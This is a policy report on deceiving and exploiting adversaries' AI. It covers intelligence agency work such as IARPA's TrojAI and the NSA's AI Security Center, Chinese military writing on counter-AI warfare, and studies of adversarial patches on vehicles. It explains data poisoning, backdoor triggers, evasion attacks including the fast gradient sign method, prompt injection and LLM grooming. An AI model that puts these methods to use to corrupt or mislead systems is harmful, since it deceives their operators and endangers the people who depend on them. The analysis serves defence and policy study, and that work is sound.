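# Deceiving and Exploiting an Adversary's AI: What Intelligence Agencies Have Studied and the Policy Questions It Raises

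## What does it mean to deceive or exploit an adversary's AI?

Counter-AI is action to deceive, degrade or exploit an opponent's artificial intelligence. Deceiving an AI system means making it give its owner a wrong answer. Exploiting it means extracting the data behind it or learning how it works. The subject lies between the older fields of military deception and computer security. It has grown because armed forces and intelligence agencies now use software for much of the watching and sorting that people used to do. The U.S. military uses a system called Maven for work that includes targeting decisions, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems, which combine many data sources to advise commanders or analysts.

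Spy agencies also have a reason to care about a rival's AI outside of battle, because it may cut them off from human sources. Drake (2022), in *Protecting American Investments in AI*, cited a telecommunications firm's 2020 estimate that Russia had more than 13 million surveillance cameras, and noted that investigators in ten Russian cities use facial recognition. Drake judges that such systems in Russia and China have in effect put human sources there out of American reach, though outsiders cannot check this.

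Sources use "counter-AI" to mean different things. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* (2024), Jude Sunderbruch, then head of the department's Cyber Crime Center, predicts a contest between AI and counter-AI, but the term is not defined. A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, uses it mainly for protecting one's own systems. Even the "offensive capabilities" in that article are red teams, staff who attack their own side's models to find weaknesses. By contrast, Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes the People's Liberation Army's "counter-AI warfare" as an attack on the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. An Australian defence essay in The Forge likewise argues that Australia should put breaking adversaries' AI ahead of building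 its own. A statement that an agency "works on counter-AI" may therefore refer to attack, defence or both.

### How a model learns, and how it goes wrong

Most of the systems at issue are machine-learning models. A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the U.S. standards agency NIST, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. In the most common kind of training, engineers supply examples with the right answers attached, such as a photograph and the label "tank". The model makes a prediction, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss. This process repeats many times across the whole collection of examples. In symbols, the goal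 is to find parameters θ that make the average loss L(f_θ(x), y) small, where x is an input, y is its correct label and f_θ(x) is the model's prediction. In deployment, the model processes new, unlabelled inputs, usually with its parameters fixed.

The model learns to recognize tanks from whatever pixel patterns separated them from everything else in the training pictures, not from a written rule. These may not be the patterns a person would use. They may include tracks and a gun barrel, but also the texture of one army's paint, or snow on the ground if most of the tank pictures came from winter. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that this reliance on features foreign to human perception may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model changes its answer while a person would not.

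People misjudge what they see because they are tired, hurried or expecting something else, and two observers seldom make exactly the same mistake. A model's mistakes come from its training data and can occur in cases where no person would hesitate. It may also assign a label with high confidence to an object unlike anything in that data, whereas a sentry would report that he had never seen such a thing.

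### From the drone to the commander's screen

Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in drone video. This system is invented, but its type is ordinary. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes computer-vision models that pick out vehicles, aircraft and ships in satellite and drone imagery.

The army first collects footage, some from its own flights and some bought or taken from public sources, and contractors draw a box around each vehicle and label it. An opponent could attempt data poisoning at this stage, corrupting the data so that the model trained on it is flawed. Kunertova notes that bad labels can leave the finished system unable to detect a whole class of objects. The opponent needs access to the data, through a hacked server, a bribed contractor or a public website from which the army gathers pictures.

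Few organisations train a vision model from scratch. This army takes a general model from a supplier, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further on its own footage. The supplied model could contain a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour activated by a particular input, the trigger. The model might find tanks correctly in every acceptance test but miss any tank with a certain mark on its turret. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the owner would notice. They also observe that, in the published research, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives in use. An opponent who planted a backdoor in this system would therefore also need to have the mark painted on the turrets. Some models have a natural trojan, a weakness that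 works like a backdoor but arose by accident in training.

Once the drone is flying, an opponent can try an evasion attack, or spoofing, which changes what the finished system sees or receives so that it gives a wrong answer. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical enemy who puts a pattern on its vehicles that leads a drone to classify them as civilian infrastructure. This method is attractive because the enemy doesn't have to break into any system. An opponent can also blind the camera, which degrades the system without deceiving it. The experts whom Kunertova consulted named the blinding of reconnaissance sensors among the most likely actions against military AI.

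The detections go onto a map, each with the model's confidence score. A second model, a language model like those behind chatbots, combines them with intercepted messages, news reports and social-media posts and drafts a paragraph for the commander. An attacker can use any of these sources for prompt injection, which means placing text in them that the language model follows as if it were an instruction. This is possible because the software joins untrusted text to the designer's own instructions in a single input. A slower method is LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it and repeat it to users.

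The person at the end of the chain is the most vulnerable component of military AI, according to Kunertova's interviews and a closed workshop in Washington. Data and algorithms come next, and computing power is the least vulnerable. The ranking surprised her, and it rests on expert opinion, not measurement. She points to the familiar problems of phishing, manipulation, bias, and skills that fade as machines take over the work. Drake adds a "technology effect", in which people prefer an answer once they hear that a machine produced it. If he is right, a commander who would question a nervous scout's report may miss the same error when it appears as a labelled box on a screen.

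An attacker can also extract information from a model, rather than put something false in as all of these attacks do. By sending a model chosen inputs and studying its outputs, the attacker can sometimes establish whether a given record was in the training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or recover details of the model's design and parameters. If the opponent extracted the vehicle finder's training pictures, it would learn which of its vehicles the army had managed to photograph and from what angle.

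### How much the attacker can see

How an attacker deceives a model depends largely on his access to it. With white-box access, he can study the model's internal parameters, θ. He holds them fixed and searches for the smallest change δ to a picture x for which f_θ(x + δ) is the answer he wants. This reverses training, which holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 such queries to get past an image classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small number for a commercial service on the internet, but the figure is little help in judging the risk to a targeting system on a closed network, because an enemy cannot submit queries to it.

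Attackers can get around this by using transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another that was trained in a similar way. The attacker builds a substitute model, uses full access to it to develop a deceptive input, and then tries that input on the real target. The taxonomy calls cases between the two extremes grey-box. In these, the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. A military model built on an open-weight one would probably be a grey-box case, since an adversary can download the same open-weight model. Capturing a drone with the military model on board could turn a black-box case into a white-box one.

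### Three aims

An attacker may want to make the AI give wrong outputs, make its owner stop trusting it, or learn secrets from it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into the usual categories of computer security: integrity (the system gives outputs that suit the attacker), availability (users cannot get outputs reliably or in time) and privacy (the system leaks information it should protect). Wrong outputs fall under integrity and stolen secrets under privacy, but distrust does not fit neatly into any category, because the system may be working perfectly when its owner switches it off.

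Drake makes this distinction for intelligence services, separating "model corruption" from "confidence erosion". He argues that any ethical organisation would pause operations once an obvious error became known, so an adversary benefits even from casting doubt on a sound programme. In the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, the army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas make a similar argument about the battlefield, suggesting that an enemy's AI be swamped with false signals and unfamiliar data until the enemy's staff no longer believe it. Both are proposals, not accounts of operations a service has carried out.

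These aims conflict. A false answer is useful only while the owner believes it, distrust requires the error to be discovered, and collection goes best if the owner notices nothing. An agency with access to a rival's model therefore has to decide what to use it for and when. Drake expects patient services to hold back their tools until the opponent's confidence in the system is unwavering. The CIA had reached much the same advice about deception in general by 1981, in a study declassified in 2015. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reprints ten maxims from that study, including one on saving deception assets for a better occasion, despite the cost of keeping them and the risk of never using them.

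### Decoys, double agents and what has changed

Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies could not hide nearly two million troops in southern England, so they tried to influence how the Germans interpreted them. Askew and Salinas describe how Operation Fortitude South used fake headquarters and equipment, radio traffic from real and imaginary units, and double agents who supplied a fictitious order of battle. General Patton took command of an army that did not exist. German planners already expected a landing near Calais, and they kept their reserves there even after the Normandy landings had begun.

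Traditional deception methods have rough counterparts in attacks on AI. A dummy tank and an evasion attack both manipulate what the observer sees, and false radio traffic resembles misleading data in a live feed. A double agent wins trust by being right about most things, much as a backdoored model does by passing its tests. But the target is different. In U.S. doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, deception targets the enemy decision-maker's thinking, and his reconnaissance is normally just the channel that carries the false picture to him. A 2022 Marine Corps publication widens the target to "the human mind, the machine the human relies on, or both".

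Some traditional deception techniques carry over poorly to AI. The first CIA maxim, Magruder's principle, is that strengthening an existing belief is easier than changing it. A vehicle classifier has no beliefs about where an enemy will land, so the principle applies only to the officer who reads its output. Another maxim, Jones's Lemma, holds that deception gets harder as the victim's channels of information multiply. By that logic, software that compares radar, heat and video should be harder to fool with plywood decoys than a pilot with a camera was, unless the deceiver can falsify several channels at once.

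There is little public evidence that deception has fooled an AI system itself rather than the people using it. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which a Chinese Red Force set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The opposing Blue Force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys, gave away its own positions and lost more than half of its fire units. The account does not separate the software's errors from the officers'. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported dummies beside mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, probably meant to deceive drones with machine vision. It added that there are no reliable data on whether they work.

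In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a company that develops decoys argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. In January 2025, he made a radio call pretending to be in a trench that Russian soldiers held, and within two minutes they came out to look. He writes that the effect on classifiers is his proposal and not something he observed.

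Two things do look new. The first is that a trick can work on every copy of a model. A thousand drones with the same software have the same blind spot, whereas human sentries differ from one another. Researchers have built "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and Vassilev and colleagues report that these also work on networks of different design. But a fix can also reach every copy. The Pokrovsk veteran expects a new false signature to work only briefly, because the other side will retrain on confirmed examples.

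The other is that the deceived party may never find out why it erred. An officer who believed a false report can go back and reread it, but no one can read a model's parameters as reasons for its answer. Drake warns that engineers and users may not notice poisoned data until large anomalies appear, and may not recognise the anomalies even then. Kunertova thinks that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that its complexity makes foreign interference hard to tell from ordinary failure. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account presents this as a danger of mixing data sources and mentions no deceiver, but a planted error could have looked the same to the analysts.

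## What have intelligence agencies said and studied in public?

Intelligence agencies have published a good deal about protecting their own AI and very little about attacking anyone else's. The public evidence comes from three kinds of source, which vary in reliability, and anything beyond them is inference. The strongest evidence is a documented programme, for which an agency has released dates, contractors or research. An official statement tells people what an agency wants them to know, so it can be true but incomplete. Former officials speak more freely, but outsiders can seldom check what they say about secret work.

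| Date | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | CIA analysts assess Soviet AI research | Documented study |
| 2019 | IARPA, a research agency for U.S. intelligence, opens its TrojAI programme | Documented programme (defensive) |
| January 2020 | Dean Souleles describes how U.S. agencies use AI; Jason Matheny warns that it is easy to attack | Official statement; former official's opinion |
| June 2022 | Brian Drake argues for counterintelligence against rival AI | Former official's opinion |
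| September 2023 | The NSA announces an AI Security Center | Official statement, then a documented organisation |
| September 2024 | An NSA official rules out an offensive role for its industry partnerships | Official statement |
| 2025 | Jennifer Ewbank calls for a counter-AI strategy | Former official's opinion |
| August 2025 | China's Ministry of State Security warns about polluted training data | Official statement |
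| March 2026 | The CIA's journal publishes an article on espionage and AI | Former official's opinion |
| By November 2026 | The NSA's centre has a new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center | Official statement |

### Measuring Soviet AI

The CIA was already studying Soviet AI in 1964 and worrying about what Soviet advances meant for national security, according to Thomas Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the agency's journal. Its analysts had noticed, for example, that Soviet researchers were using supervised learning (training on labelled examples) to judge quickly how serious a burn was.

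The CIA released the 1964 report in 2018 in response to a records request, and The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence Research in the USSR* dates the report to September 1964. The analysts relied mainly on openly published Soviet literature. They judged that Soviet progress in pattern recognition, machine learning and automated search for solutions compared favourably with American work, but that Soviet research on planning was at a very early stage. They thought decision-making machines would help the Soviet state when it had incomplete data or more data than people could handle. They expected a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one to gain a great deal if such machines ever improved economic or strategic planning.

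In their preface and summary, the analysts assess Soviet AI but do not discuss misleading it. The work they describe was mostly theory and laboratory models, so there was little to mislead. The report is good evidence that the CIA followed a rival's AI early on, but calling it the beginning of counter-AI would be an inference.

### TrojAI and the warnings of 2018 to 2020

By 2018 American officials were worrying about what rivals might do to American AI. Jim Baker, who had recently been the FBI's general counsel, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that nations would try to "identify, steal, and corrupt or otherwise counteract" the AI of others. His prediction covers every nation, including the United States, but he presented it as a problem for counterintelligence, which protects a country's own secrets and disrupts spying against it.

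The first large documented programme in this record followed a year later. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, held a briefing for bidders in February 2019, published its call for proposals in May and accepted them until July. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, four lead contractors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) built detectors, and four other organisations, including NIST and Sandia National Laboratory, tested them. The detector checks whether a finished model contains a trojan before anyone deploys it. In IARPA's example, a model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

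IARPA chose to check finished models because guarding the training data is hard. Modern datasets are often vast, public and gathered from many contributors, and a trojan in a model trained by someone else might survive further training. The agency posted the contractors' scores on a public leaderboard and has released the datasets and a final report on the detectors.

The stated purpose of TrojAI is entirely defensive. But testing a trojan detector requires models with known trojans, which someone has to plant. That skill would be useful to an attacker, although nothing in IARPA's account suggests that anyone has used it for attack. *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a set of essays from the Texas National Security Review, mentions both TrojAI and a second IARPA programme, SAILS, in its discussion of data poisoning.

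In January 2020 Dean Souleles, chief technology adviser to the second-ranking official in U.S. intelligence, described some of the agencies' uses of AI, though he could not discuss them all. According to Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020), software was scanning the world's news for signs of crisis, helping to warn sailors about pirates, and predicting which NSA searches of intercepted data would raise a legal problem. His main complaint was about training data, because an agency cannot hire anonymous online workers to label classified pictures.

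In the same article, Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA who was by then running a research centre at Georgetown University, warned about attacks on AI. "Current methods are brittle," he said. He explained that nobody had designed the celebrated systems of the day, which won at Go or recognised faces, to withstand adversaries who would spend billions to defeat them. He mentioned trojans and model inversion (recovering training data from a finished model), and called the work on such problems piecemeal. TrojAI was already under way by then, so he evidently did not think one programme was enough.

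The article also contains a rare hint about offensive uses of AI. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had said that he wanted AI to find vulnerabilities in systems that the NSA might need to enter for foreign intelligence. His statement shows official interest in using AI to break into computers, but it doesn't establish an interest in attacking AI, since those computers may or may not have AI running on them.

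### Drake's case for counterintelligence against rival AI

In June 2022, Brian Drake argued that the United States was neglecting efforts both to protect the intelligence community's major AI investments and to "negate adversary AI ecosystems", because those investments did not include counterintelligence missions. Drake had just left the Defense Intelligence Agency, where he was the first director of AI and managed more than $20 million of research.

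Some of his evidence is concrete. The U.S. government's counterintelligence guide for companies, last updated in 2013, did not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the FBI office that deals with industry had no mission to protect AI from foreign spies. His evidence about Russia and China is weaker. He thinks their intelligence services are "likely posturing" themselves to attack the AI that American agencies use, but he gives no case in which they had done so.

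In one of his scenarios, a rival tries to deprive the Pentagon of an AI system without interacting with the model, corrupting data or writing code. One of the rival's state-owned firms makes a small, public investment in the company that supplies the system, and the Pentagon's own procurement rules may then force the Pentagon to cut ties with that company.

Drake's recommendations are narrower than his talk of negating rival AI suggests. The offensive step he proposes is for the United States, together with industry, to use its offensive cyber authorities against those who attack American data, algorithms and computing infrastructure. This would stop an attacker without deceiving the attacker's AI. He regrets the lack of countermeasures to Russian and Chinese surveillance but does not describe any. He had moved to Accrete.AI Government, a company that could benefit from the spending he recommends.

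In July 2026, Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had directed national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum technology.

### The NSA's centre

On 28 September 2023 Nakasone announced that the NSA would open an AI Security Center. An internal study had prompted the decision, but press accounts differ on what it found. According to Breaking Defense, it found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit vulnerabilities in American and allied AI. Bruce Schneier, in *NSA AI Security Center*, quoted another account, in which it found that securing AI models from theft and sabotage was a major national security challenge. Only the first account implies that the NSA had already seen adversaries pursuing such attacks.

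Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The three verbs correspond roughly to poisoning and backdoors, spoofing, and the extraction of training data. He placed the new centre inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies, because he considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility". Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, reported for the Defense Department that he predicted adversaries would try to co-opt American advances in AI and "corrupt our application of it". A year later, in a U.S. Air Force account, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, described the centre in the same defensive terms, speaking of protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly.

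Congress then gave the centre a basis in law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, part of the annual defence act. The section also legally defines "counter-artificial intelligence", a term that officials and commentators had used loosely. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the next year's act, required the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. This duty is public, but the director may issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form.

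The most direct official comment on offence came in September 2024 from Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The Washington Times (2024) reported that she was adamant that the centre's work with private companies played no role in America's offensive cyber operations. The centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming closer partnerships with a few large AI developers, which she did not name. She wanted to share what the NSA knew about foreign states that attack or misuse AI, so that the companies could stop them.

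Walter's assurance covers the partnerships but not the rest of the NSA's work. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as defending networks, and a weakness its experts find in one AI system may exist in a rival's system of similar design. It is not publicly known whether the defenders share such findings with the collectors. In the same article, another NSA official said the agency had bought a device that hackers were targeting and had its own experts examine it, while working with four companies to limit the damage. The examination was for defence, but an attacker would learn much the same from it.

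By November 2026 the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page had replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name therefore doesn't mean that the centre deals only with machines cleverer than people. The page's definition of SI security repeats Nakasone's definition of AI security almost word for word.

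The NSA also says there that adversaries "are using and testing tools" against American systems of this kind, but it gives no examples, so this remains an official claim without public evidence. The declared goal is to defend the nation's systems. The NSA also promises a "hacker mindset" and a readiness to "preemptively intervene", which might suggest attack, but both phrases appear under the heading of detecting and countering vulnerabilities.

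### What former CIA officers recommend

Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, argued in The Cipher Brief in 2025 for a counter-AI strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts. The defensive part includes training models to resist deceptive inputs by exposing them to such inputs, and monitoring systems in use for odd behaviour. The offensive part consists of red teams testing one's own systems and includes no operations against a foreign AI. The strategic part is mostly coordination: shared intelligence on threats, international standards, and people trained in both AI and security.

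Her strongest claim is that she saw "firsthand" at the CIA how hostile operations against AI were changing the threat. That is more than most former officials have said, and it may well be true. But her examples are either hypothetical, such as a bank whose loan software an insider has biased, or taken from published research, such as a 2020 experiment that recovered faces from a facial-recognition model. She doesn't name the attacker or the target in any real attack by a state on an AI system. Her article is therefore evidence of senior-level concern about such attacks, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

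Mulligan's 2026 article is closer to espionage as most people picture it. Mulligan served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America, and now works at the RAND Corporation. The CIA reviewed his text for classified material, but the views are his own. He says he is writing mainly about what officers ought to do and makes few claims about current operations.

Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI, because an officer who doesn't understand the jargon won't recognise a valuable secret. His list of useful topics includes the security of AI models, new sources of training data and military uses of AI. An agency that wanted to poison or probe a rival's model would need this kind of information, though he doesn't make that connection. He sets covert action aside, saying only that AI's consequences for it are "profound".

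Mulligan's advice on surveillance does amount to a way of defeating a rival's AI, though without tampering with the system itself. Suppose an officer leaves a memory card for an agent by gluing it inside a paper cup and dropping the cup in the street. Software that has watched thousands of people may detect him if he sets the cup down too carefully. If he tosses it like any other litter, Mulligan doubts that any system could tell him from the crowd, unless it had already flagged him. Mulligan also warns that a security service can use the same route-planning software as an officer to predict where the officer will go, so he advises officers to add their own idiosyncratic choices to whatever the software suggests.

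### Allied work

The British government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ among its partners. Its publicly stated purpose is protection, like that of the NSA's centre.

In Australia, the more aggressive ideas have come from the essay in The Forge, a Defence website. The author thinks Australia cannot afford to match its rivals in building AI, and proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", to exploit AI's dependence on data and on predictable behaviour. The essay is one person's proposal, not Australian policy.

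Its factual claims need checking. The essay says the United States spent and allocated around $875 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table puts that year's entire US defence budget at $766.6 billion and annual pledges for military AI research at no more than about $2.5 billion. It also says the United States and China both have large-scale offensive cyber tools whose uses include countering an adversary's AI. That claim would be important if it were well supported, but the essay attributes the American tools to DARPA "under U.S. Cyber Command", and DARPA is a separate research agency that does not run cyber operations.

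### China's warnings and its military writing

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, issued a warning about training data in August 2025. Zou (2025) summarised it for China Daily in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. The ministry wrote that false, fabricated and biased text often contaminates AI training data, and it cited research in which 0.01 percent false text in the data raised harmful outputs by 11.2 percent. It also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one AI enters the training data of the next. It proposed closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning.

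In Zou's account, the ministry does not accuse any foreign state. Zhang Xi, a professor in Beijing, alleges deliberate attacks, and his example is foreign-made models that produced "separatist" content about Tibet. This is a poor example of poisoning, since a model trained on foreign writing about Tibet would produce such content even if nobody had poisoned it. Shen Yang, another professor whom Zou quotes, thought that such malicious acts were usually isolated rather than coordinated. Yet Lan (2025), in *AI*, a column in the state magazine Beijing Review, described the same warning as covering data poisoning and explained poisoning as a deliberate cyberattack.

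The ministry published its warning on its WeChat account, which the Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* describes as a key part of the ministry's effort to educate the public, with many posts about the tricks of foreign spies. The warning therefore shows what the ministry wants citizens to worry about, but it is weak evidence of what its officers have detected.

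In April 2026, Global Times' *China's state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) carried another warning. At about the same time, OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) recorded reports of a covert trade in China that injects false data and backdoors into large models. The entry's machine-written summary mentions foreign interference but names no country. The activity seems at least as likely to be a commercial racket as an intelligence operation.

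Chinese military authors write much more openly about attack. Peter Singer and Tye Graham drew on a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, to describe the army's "counter-AI warfare" in Defense One. The article recommends attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Forces would attack data by feeding in junk and corrupted examples, or by coating a vehicle and even imitating another vehicle's engine vibration so that it registers as something else. They would attack algorithms with inputs crafted to send a system on fruitless searches. They could attack computing power by bombing data centres, or by flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise until the enemy's computers can't keep up.

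A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers, also cited by Defense One, lists backdoors and data pollution among the available techniques. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* finds that Chinese writers expect militaries to try to shape an opponent's perceptions by manipulating its data and algorithms. According to Chinascope, a People's Daily article on January 1, 2026 said that AI-driven electronic warfare was moving from theory to active deployment, and described decoys that make an opponent waste its firepower.

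There are signs that China is putting theory into practice. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills to train pilots to see through decoys. Chinese companies also sell inflatable decoys of radar vehicles and camouflage against radar and heat sensors, though armies were buying camouflage and dummies long before AI. Neither the drills nor the products prove that the Chinese military can reliably fool a foreign AI system. All of this evidence also concerns the military. The public writing of China's civilian intelligence service focuses on defense, as the NSA's does.

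American officers and commentators have proposed attacks on AI much like those proposed in PLA Daily. In a student thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Major Brian Strom urged the United States to invest in attacks that deceive machine-learning algorithms. C4ISRNET's opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) suggested polluting the data of Chinese language models or attacking the instructions that users give them. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* proposes covert poisoning outright. The mistaken impression that China plans attacks on AI while the United States only defends comes partly from comparing Chinese military commentary with the websites of American agencies.

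### The missing offensive record

None of these documents, speeches and articles describes an intelligence agency deceiving or corrupting another state's AI, or a funded programme to do so. The one programme they document, TrojAI, and the one organisation, the NSA's centre, are both defensive. The proposals for attack come from students, commentators and former officials. The Chinese military texts describe methods and training but do not identify an operation against a foreign system.

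There are reasons to suspect that offensive work exists anyway. The NSA's job includes getting into foreign computer systems, more and more of which contain AI, and it would be odd if the agency studied the rest of those systems but not the models. Attack and defence also draw on the same knowledge. Singer and Graham argue that the products Chinese companies sell to protect AI, such as Tencent's red-team tools, also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's AI. The same reasoning would apply to TrojAI's contractors.

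These are reasons to think that an agency could do such work and might want to, but they don't show that any agency has tried. An agency may find it easier to steal a rival's files or recruit an engineer than to corrupt a model and hope that the error appears at a useful moment. The public silence is hard to interpret, because a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and the agency responsible would have good reason to keep quiet.

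## How can AI that reads cameras and sensors be fooled?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on fooling image-recognition software and defending it. The attacks work very well on digital pictures, where the attacker can change any pixel. They are much less reliable on a real vehicle seen from a moving drone, and that difference is the main reason experts disagree about how much armies should worry.

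### The search for a damaging change

An evasion attack begins with a finished model and an input that the model handles correctly. The attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error as large as possible within a set limit:

maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As in the formula for training, x is the picture, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model and L is the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters θ unchanged and chooses δ, a list of amounts to add to the pixel values. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, often taken as the largest change to any single value, and ε is its limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, no value may change by more than 3% of the full range, which a person would hardly notice.

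An attacker with white-box access can compute δ from the gradient instead of guessing it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, adds ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

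Such changes exist partly because a picture contains so many values. A very simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the results and answer "tank" if the total is above zero. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, an attacker who moves each value by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 0.0006 per value, or about 1.8 altogether. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.03, because most of its effects cancel out. A model can therefore cope with a dusty lens and still fail on a change that someone has searched for. Real networks are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes much as this sum does.

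Ordinary training also contributes to the problem because it rewards the model for right answers on the training pictures but does not penalize it for answering differently on x and x + δ.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), tested how altering pictures affected a small model that sorted them into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The model classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. When the attacker knew everything about the model, its accuracy fell to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. When the attacker knew neither the training data nor the design and had to develop the attack on a substitute model, accuracy still fell to 18%. RAND advised the Pentagon to protect such details, but in this experiment secrecy preserved only ten percentage points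 of accuracy. The model was deliberately simple and the attacker could alter every pixel, so the results are weak evidence of how such attacks would affect a camera pointed at a real truck.

### From pixels to paint

An army that wants to hide a truck usually can't edit the enemy's video, because it would first have to break into the enemy's network. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder there could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. The army therefore has to change the truck itself, for example by attaching a printed patch. The patch can be as colourful as the army likes, but it covers only part of the truck, and the army can't control how the camera will capture it.

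Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put these conditions into the mathematics. In simplified form, the picture that reaches the model is

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · C(T(δ))

where δ is now the printed design and α marks the part of the picture that the decal covers. T bends and shrinks the design to match the camera's height and angle, and C stands for the changes that printing makes to it. The attacker then looks for the design that works best on average over many heights, angles and print variations. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

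A pattern designed to work across many vehicles and views is much less effective than one designed for a single image. In one simulation, Shrestha and colleagues attacked software that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When they designed a printable decal for each frame separately, the attack succeeded in all 24 frames they tried and made the software miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal designed for every vehicle and view succeeded in 10 of the same 24 frames and made the software miss only 3% of the pixels outside it. Pictures of software failing to detect a vehicle can therefore be misleading if the pattern was designed for that one picture.

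A camera captures less of a pattern's fine detail from farther away. At a resolution of 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. If the design is 256 dots across, each pixel blends together about seven dots of its width. In the simulation, the decal succeeded against 69% of vehicles seen from nearly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but against less than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also depended on the viewing angle, falling from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical. Lighting had a smaller effect, with success rates between 11% and 17% over the day.

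Bad conditions can hinder either the attacker or the detection software. When Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), sun glare and dust distorted the patches but also made the Jeep harder for the software to recognise. An attacker can simulate weather when designing a patch, but *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that this did not necessarily produce a better one.

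To measure how much the pattern adds to simply covering part of the vehicle, Shrestha and colleagues compared their decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Against detectors, the programs that draw a box around each vehicle, the special decal never did more than 2.6 percentage points better. Between half and nine-tenths of its apparent success came from having any decal on the vehicle at all. Studies that leave out this comparison may overstate the pattern's effect.

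### RAND's 2022 study

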